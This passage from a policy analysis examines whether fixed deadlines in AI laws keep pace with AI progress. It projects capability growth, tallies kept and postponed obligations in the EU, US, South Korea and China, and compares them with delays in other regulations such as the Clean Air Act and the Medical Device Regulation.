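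Slow adoption adds a last delay. Todd estimates that AI assisted with only about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, although models available then could have helped with many more. In December 2027, national inspectors will probably spend more time on products made possible by the AI of 2025 than on the newest models' capabilities. The Commission's AI Office will deal with the newest models directly, and under Kumar and Manning's median forecast it could have 117 systemic-risk models to supervise by the end of 2027.

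### Low, central and high cases

The table combines the projections for the best public models. The 1 July 2027 column shows where each trend would be while there is still time to change plans.

| Case | What has to happen | 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Growth slows at once to the long-run pace, doubling every 7 months | 83 hours | 137 hours | 300 hours |
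| Central | The 2026 pace continues, doubling every 3.6 months | 164 hours | 435 hours | 2,000 hours |
| High | Public models catch up with the acceleration inside Anthropic, doubling every 2.3 months | 350 hours | 1,600 hours | 17,000 hours |

For December 2027, the central case deserves the most weight because the pace had held up to November 2026, and the low case requires it to halve immediately. Limits on reinforcement learning or power could slow progress later in 2027, but by then much of the growth before the first deadline would already have happened. A political decision to pause, which Lifland and colleagues call for, could also lead to the low case.

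The high projection is 12 times the low one for December 2027 and 57 times for August 2028, so planning around any single figure isn't sensible. Because regulated products take a long time to develop, anyone writing guidance for them can base it on models already on sale and leave room to revise the parts about agents.

The most useful observation in mid-2027 will be how much the best horizon has grown since November 2026 on the same set of tasks. If it has doubled, the low case is likely; a fourfold increase would support the central case, and an eightfold or ninefold increase would support the high case. Comparing results on the same tasks avoids most of the doubt about how long the tasks take people.

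That test could miss an acceleration that compounds slowly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon on 1 July 2027 will be about 180 hours, too close to the central figure of 164 for METR to tell them apart. The pace of research inside the companies would be a better guide. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027. If that happens, and if METR repeats its study and finds Anthropic's models gaining well over 29 points a year, the higher figures for August 2028 become much more plausible. A return towards 15 points a year would support the low case, even if the models released that summer still looked impressive.

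## How often fixed dates have been overtaken

Twelve obligations in the main AI laws of the EU, the United States, South Korea and China were first due to take effect by early December 2026. Governments kept eight of those dates, moved three and withdrew one. The count includes only obligations that bind people who develop, sell or use AI and whose dates a government fixed in advance. Each obligation counts once, and its date counts as kept if the obligation started to apply that day, even if a government later weakened or repealed it. The proportions are only a rough guide because the count leaves out other AI rules from American states and Chinese ministries.

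| Obligation | Date fixed | Due | Outcome | Main cause of change | Had AI outgrown the definition by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, reporting duty | October 2023 | 28 January 2024 | Kept, revoked a year later | – | No |
| EU, first eight bans and AI literacy | July 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Kept | – | In one place: the emotion recognition ban misses text |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | January 2025 | 15 May 2025 | Withdrawn | Politics | No |
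| EU, new general-purpose models | July 2024 | 2 August 2025 | Kept | – | Yes: 33 models above a threshold meant for the most advanced |
| China, labelling of AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Kept | – | No |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Kept | – | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | December 2024 | 22 January 2026 | Kept, fines deferred | – | No |
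| Colorado's 2024 act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Moved, then replaced | Politics | No |
| EU, transparency duties | July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Kept | – | No |
| EU, marking of content by existing systems | July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Moved 4 months | Readiness | No |
| EU, high-risk systems in listed areas | July 2024 | 2 August 2026 | Moved 16 months | Readiness | Partly: general-purpose agents have no single purpose |
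| EU, ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images | July 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Kept | – | No |

Lack of readiness was the main cause of the two EU changes, and politics was the main cause of the two American ones. The delay to the EU's high-risk date is the hardest to classify, because European leaders already wanted to simplify regulation before the standards fell behind schedule. If that delay is counted as political, politics was the main cause of three of the four changes. Either way, AI progress did not cause any of them.

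The EU's threshold for systemic-risk models was the rule that AI had most clearly outgrown, but the duties tied to it still took effect on the original date. If that case also counts as overtaken, the total rises to five of the 12, one of them because of advances in AI capability. When too many models cross a threshold, legislators have little reason to move the date, because changing the threshold fixes the problem more directly. The number of moved dates is therefore a poor measure of whether rules still fit the technology.

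The next table shows how the totals change under other rules for inclusion.

| Dates included | Total | Kept | Changed: readiness | Changed: politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 12 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Only laws passed by a legislature | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Only dates fixed at least a year ahead | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Main count plus dates for public bodies | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The last row adds three EU dates: August 2025 for supervisory bodies, August 2026 for the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and August 2026 for regulatory sandboxes. Legislators postponed the sandbox date by a year, probably because member states were not ready. The legal date for supervisory bodies did not change, but member states were late in naming their authorities.

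Governments changed three of the six dates they had fixed at least a year ahead and one of the six they had fixed at shorter notice. That difference could easily be chance. If the four changes had fallen at random among the 12 dates, three or more would have landed in the longer-notice group 27% of the time. The overall rate is also uncertain, because four changes in 12 are compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 65%. Even that range assumes the cases are independent, but a single EU law made two of the changes.

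### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a borderline case. The ruling and opposition parties agreed on the law before its approval in December 2024, according to MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026). It took effect on 22 January 2026, but the science ministry had already decided not to punish companies at first. Yoo's *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (2026) reports a grace period of at least a year for both investigations and fines. Companies can eventually be fined for offences such as failing to appoint a representative in the country or refusing an inspection (Cooley, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, 2026).

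Even then, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $22,500, according to Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Min quotes the ministry as wanting an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". If that counts as changing the date, governments changed five of the 12 dates, not four. But the date had some effect even without fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American exporters to check that they comply before they launch a product in Korea.

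Min also criticises the ministry's draft decree of September 2025 for setting its threshold for high-performance AI at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and expects that "very few models will ever meet the criteria". That was fair in early 2026 but is a poor forecast, since Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that the number of models above that level will rise from seven at the end of 2025 to 81 at the end of 2028. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* questions more generally whether the law, after nearly 13 months of preparation, can keep pace with the technology.

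China gave companies less than six months to prepare for its rules on labelling AI-generated content. Its internet regulator released the rules on 14 March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on how to label the content, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the rules took effect on 1 September as planned. Publishing both documents on the same day avoided the problem that delayed the EU's high-risk rules, though a labelling standard is much easier to write than one on risk management or training data. China's regulators also did not need a parliament's consent or work from a separate standards body.

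The text of *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in AGORA requires a label that users can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Online platforms must check the metadata of uploads and tell viewers that content is AI-generated if they find a hidden label. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, platforms must say that it might be. If they find only traces of AI generation, they must mark it as suspected. Providers can omit the visible or audible label at a user's request, but must then keep records for at least six months.

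The rules apply to text, images, audio, video and anything else that AI generates, with no threshold of compute or quality, so they still cover the output of better models. But better models can make the rules harder to enforce. If someone strips the metadata, a platform has to rely on traces of AI generation in the content, and those become fainter as generators improve.

### Postponed EU laws outside AI

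The EU has often postponed laws that had nothing to do with AI. The table gives three well-known examples.

| Law | First date | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, on financial markets | 3 January 2017 | 3 January 2018 |
| Medical Device Regulation, general date | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| Medical Device Regulation, end of the transition for older devices | 26 May 2024 | 31 December 2027 or 2028, depending on risk |
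| Deforestation Regulation, large and medium companies | 30 December 2024 | 30 December 2025, then 30 December 2026 |
| Deforestation Regulation, small companies | 30 June 2025 | 30 June 2026, then 30 June 2027 |

MiFID II needed new computer systems for reporting and supervising trades. The EU's financial markets authority told the Commission that neither national regulators nor trading venues would have them ready in time, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. The Commission proposed the delay in February 2016, almost eleven months before the law was due to apply, and kept working on the detailed rules so that companies could prepare, according to EUbusiness. By contrast, the AI Omnibus appeared nine days before the date it moved.

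The Medical Device Regulation is the closest parallel to the AI Act's high-risk rules. The EU gave Covid-19 as its reason for the first postponement, but In Compliance Magazine's *EU's MDR Date of Application Delayed Until 2021* says the date was already unrealistic because standards and guidance were late, databases were unfinished and there were too few certifying bodies. Citeline's *EU's MDR One-Year Delay Now Official As Amending Regulation Is Published* adds that manufacturers had spent a year lobbying for a delay. In 2023 the EU extended the transition for older devices, and the Council of the EU cites the continuing shortage of certifying bodies, manufacturers' lack of preparation and the risk that hospitals would run out of critical devices.

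This affects the AI Act because many of the same bodies will assess the AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The transition for the riskiest older devices ends seven months before that date, and the transition for other older devices ends five months after it. The certifying bodies will therefore start assessing AI while they face a rush of other work.

The Deforestation Regulation requires companies to show that products such as coffee, soya and wood don't come from recently cleared forest. Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* (2025) describes the first delay, of 12 months, which legislators granted in December 2024. The European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments in the implementation* describes the second. LexBlog (2026) attributes it to doubts about the IT system and calls for simpler rules. The latest date still stood in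 late October 2026, when Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) discussed possible violations by palm oil companies.

Two of these three laws needed a second postponement, which suggests that moving a date doesn't alone solve the problem that made it unworkable. But these examples can't show how often EU dates slip, because they are well known for slipping and few people discuss the dates that held. The General Data Protection Regulation applied on 25 May 2018 as planned, after a two-year transition. America's best-known delay, to the REAL ID Act of 2005, is longer. The act set federal standards for driving licences, and *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) puts its enforcement date of May 2025 at 17 years after the first compliance deadline.

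### How often American agencies meet their deadlines

Studies that count every deadline of a certain kind avoid this bias. Gersen and O'Connell, in *Deadlines in administrative law*, examined the deadlines Congress sets for federal agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, they found that agencies met only 27% of their deadlines for new rules between 1988 and 2003. Deadlines still sped up rules by about 100 days on average, and the average rule took 511 days. GAO found a similar failure rate at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was late with 256 of 338 actions that the Clean Air Act required.

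Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, reports a better record for 1995 to 2014, with agencies meeting between 46% and 51% of deadlines. Part of the difference may come from generous counting, because Atherley treats temporary rules as finished ones and favours the agency where the records don't give an exact day. Only about 2,700 of the roughly 4,320 deadlines have usable results, and agencies missed about 1,400 of those. Depending on what happened with the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 30% to 68%.

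These deadlines are for agencies to write rules, not for companies to obey them, so they are a good guide to whether an AI law's supporting material will be ready on time but a poor guide to whether the law itself will apply on time. Colorado's attorney general, the European Commission's guideline writers and the European standards bodies all have similar tasks. If a law can work only when three such tasks are finished on time, and each independently has a 50% chance, all three will be on time in one case out of eight. The chances usually aren't independent, since one understaffed office may be responsible for several tasks, but the example shows why a legislator shouldn't rely on all of them being finished on time.

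Agencies are more likely to meet deadlines when someone can force them to act. Atherley found that they met nearly 80% of deadlines set by courts. Congress has also written "hammer provisions", which impose a specific result if an agency is late. A 1990 food labelling law, for example, would have made the Food and Drug Administration's draft rules final if the agency did not finish them within 24 months. The Congressional Research Service describes a case study in which the FDA, which habitually missed deadlines, substantially met this one. But it neglected other duties and arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions.

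### The Clean Air Act's deadlines for car makers

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. The bill's supporters knew that the technology to meet these limits did not yet exist. Senator John Sherman Cooper argued that without a fixed standard "you won't get the maximum effort", according to an interview reprinted in the Congressional Record.

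The manufacturers said the standards were technically unfeasible, while environmentalists warned that any extension would let them stall forever. In 1973 the head of the EPA granted an extra year but set interim standards, as Time reported. The EPA and Congress extended the dates three times in all, to the 1978 model year. In 1976 the industry supported a Senate filibuster that blocked a wider bill containing a further extension. It then faced having to stop its production lines in the late summer of 1977, when work on the 1978 models was due to begin. *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) describes the intense lobbying by manufacturers and the car workers' union that followed. Congress gave the manufacturers new dates that August.

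| Pollutant | 1970 limit (grams per mile) | Original year | 1977 limit | New year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1.0 | 1981 |

Two of the law's standards took effect five years late and a third six years late. But manufacturers had started fitting catalytic converters in 1975, and new cars met the amended standards in 1981, according to the EPA's *Milestones*. The interim limits in force in 1977 were about 63% below the 1970 level for hydrocarbons and 56% below it for carbon monoxide. The industry would probably have moved more slowly without the deadlines, though nobody can know by how much.

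Congress worried that car technology would arrive too late, whereas the main problem for AI legislators is that the systems their laws cover tend to change before the deadline. The comparison with cars works better for the technology that companies need for compliance. Marks that survive editing, reliable tests for dangerous abilities and secure test environments all lag behind the models. An ambitious deadline might speed up their development, as it did for catalytic converters, provided that legislators are ready to set interim requirements if the deadline proves too early.

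The 1977 law also introduced a penalty to remove the profit from delay for factories and power plants. Each quarter, a late company had to pay roughly what it saved by not installing and running the required equipment, minus what it spent on catching up. The AI Omnibus included no similar penalty, so companies that had ignored the August 2026 date profited from doing so.

### Fixed dates and the alternatives

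Cooper's argument is still the best one for a fixed date. Companies can plan around it, and they have a reason to start before they know exactly how to comply. Both advantages depend on companies believing that the date will hold. Suppose a company that prepares early wastes *w* if legislators move the date, and a company that waits loses *f* if they don't, through fines or rushed work. If the chance of a delay is *q*, preparing early is cheaper on average when

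(1 − *q*) × *f* > *q* × *w*

At the one-in-three rate from the main count, *f* has to be more than half of *w*. If companies come to expect a delay two times out of three, *f* has to be more than twice *w*. Each postponement therefore weakens the next deadline unless legislators also raise the penalties. South Korea's deferral of fines has a similar effect, because it makes *f* very small even though the date is certain.

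The best argument against fixed dates is that legislators can't know how long it will take to get standards, staff and software ready. When these are late, companies can't reasonably comply, and legislators have to intervene in a hurry. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Approval of "Stop-the-Clock" Directive*, welcomed the EU's postponement of sustainability rules because it would give companies more time to adapt and spare them unnecessary expense. The delay did help companies that had not started, but those that had already paid for compliance gained much less.

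Fixed dates resist lobbying fairly well because changing one takes a new law, and if legislators do nothing, the rule applies. This protection fails when enforcing the rule would cause visible harm, such as the idle factories car makers could point to in 1977 or the possible shortages device makers could point to in 2023. It also weakens when postponements are common. In September 2025 the Product Compliance Institute's *Reform of the EU chemicals law paused* (2025) described a delay to chemical-labelling rules as part of a wider EU retreat from ambitious reforms. Two months later Euronews (2025) quoted Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird, who thought members of the European Parliament might hesitate to reopen laws they had passed so recently. A large majority of them later voted to move the AI Act's dates.

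A date that depends on readiness spares companies from following standards that don't exist, but it gives them less certainty and can reward slowness. Companies' experts sit on the committees that write technical standards, and if the law starts only when the standards are finished, their employers benefit from every month of disagreement. Lobbying also moves from parliament to the officials who declare that everything is ready, and fewer people watch those officials. A latest possible date, like the one in the Commission's original Omnibus proposal, limits these problems.

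The EU used a better kind of condition when it extended the transition for medical devices in 2023. According to EUbusiness, manufacturers got the extra time only if their devices were safe and they had already taken steps towards certification. This helped companies that were waiting for certification without rewarding those that had done nothing. EU legislators could have set a similar condition in 2026, for example by offering the extra 16 months only to providers that had registered their high-risk systems and started a risk assessment. Checking this would have meant more work for authorities that were themselves not ready.

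Scheduled reviews deal with outdated definitions more than with unworkable dates. Companies know when a rule might change, and regulators have a regular chance to consider new evidence. But a review changes nothing if nobody has to act on it. California's technology department can only advise the legislature, and in the 1990s American officials let three and a half years pass after experts had recommended reviewing the computer export limits at least every twelve months. The interval between reviews also has to suit the pace of the technology. Atherley notes that some American energy-efficiency rules are on a six-year cycle. At the growth rate given by Epoch AI, 4.6-fold a year, the compute of the largest AI training run would grow more than 9,000-fold between such reviews.

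The AI cases suggest that giving regulators the power to change a threshold isn't enough to keep it current, although this should be faster than amending the law. Legislatures delegate such decisions because agencies have more information and expertise, according to Gersen and O'Connell. Yet the European Commission had not changed the 10^25 FLOP threshold two years after the AI Act entered into force, and Min complains that South Korea's ministry chose not to add to the list of high-risk uses. Regulators have a reason to leave a threshold alone, because changing it is sure to annoy someone and they can usually avoid blame for doing nothing. Legislators could reverse this incentive with a hammer provision, under which the threshold would rise by a set factor each year unless the regulator published reasons to keep it. Companies would then know the default well in advance, but a busy regulator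 might let the threshold rise past models that still pose a risk.

Rules without a technical definition need the least forecasting. China's labelling rules, most of the EU's bans and Colorado's replacement act apply whatever the technology, so companies can't avoid them by building a slightly smaller model. But broad rules also cover many harmless systems, and companies may not know what they have to do. This is already a problem with the EU's high-risk requirements, which standards are supposed to explain for sectors as different as healthcare and policing. Raposo (Verfassungsblog, 2026) objects that a standard workable in one sector may be close to meaningless in another. A duty to make a system "accurate" or "robust" needs far more explanation than a duty to label content, and if the law leaves out a technical definition, standards bodies, regulators and courts have to write one.
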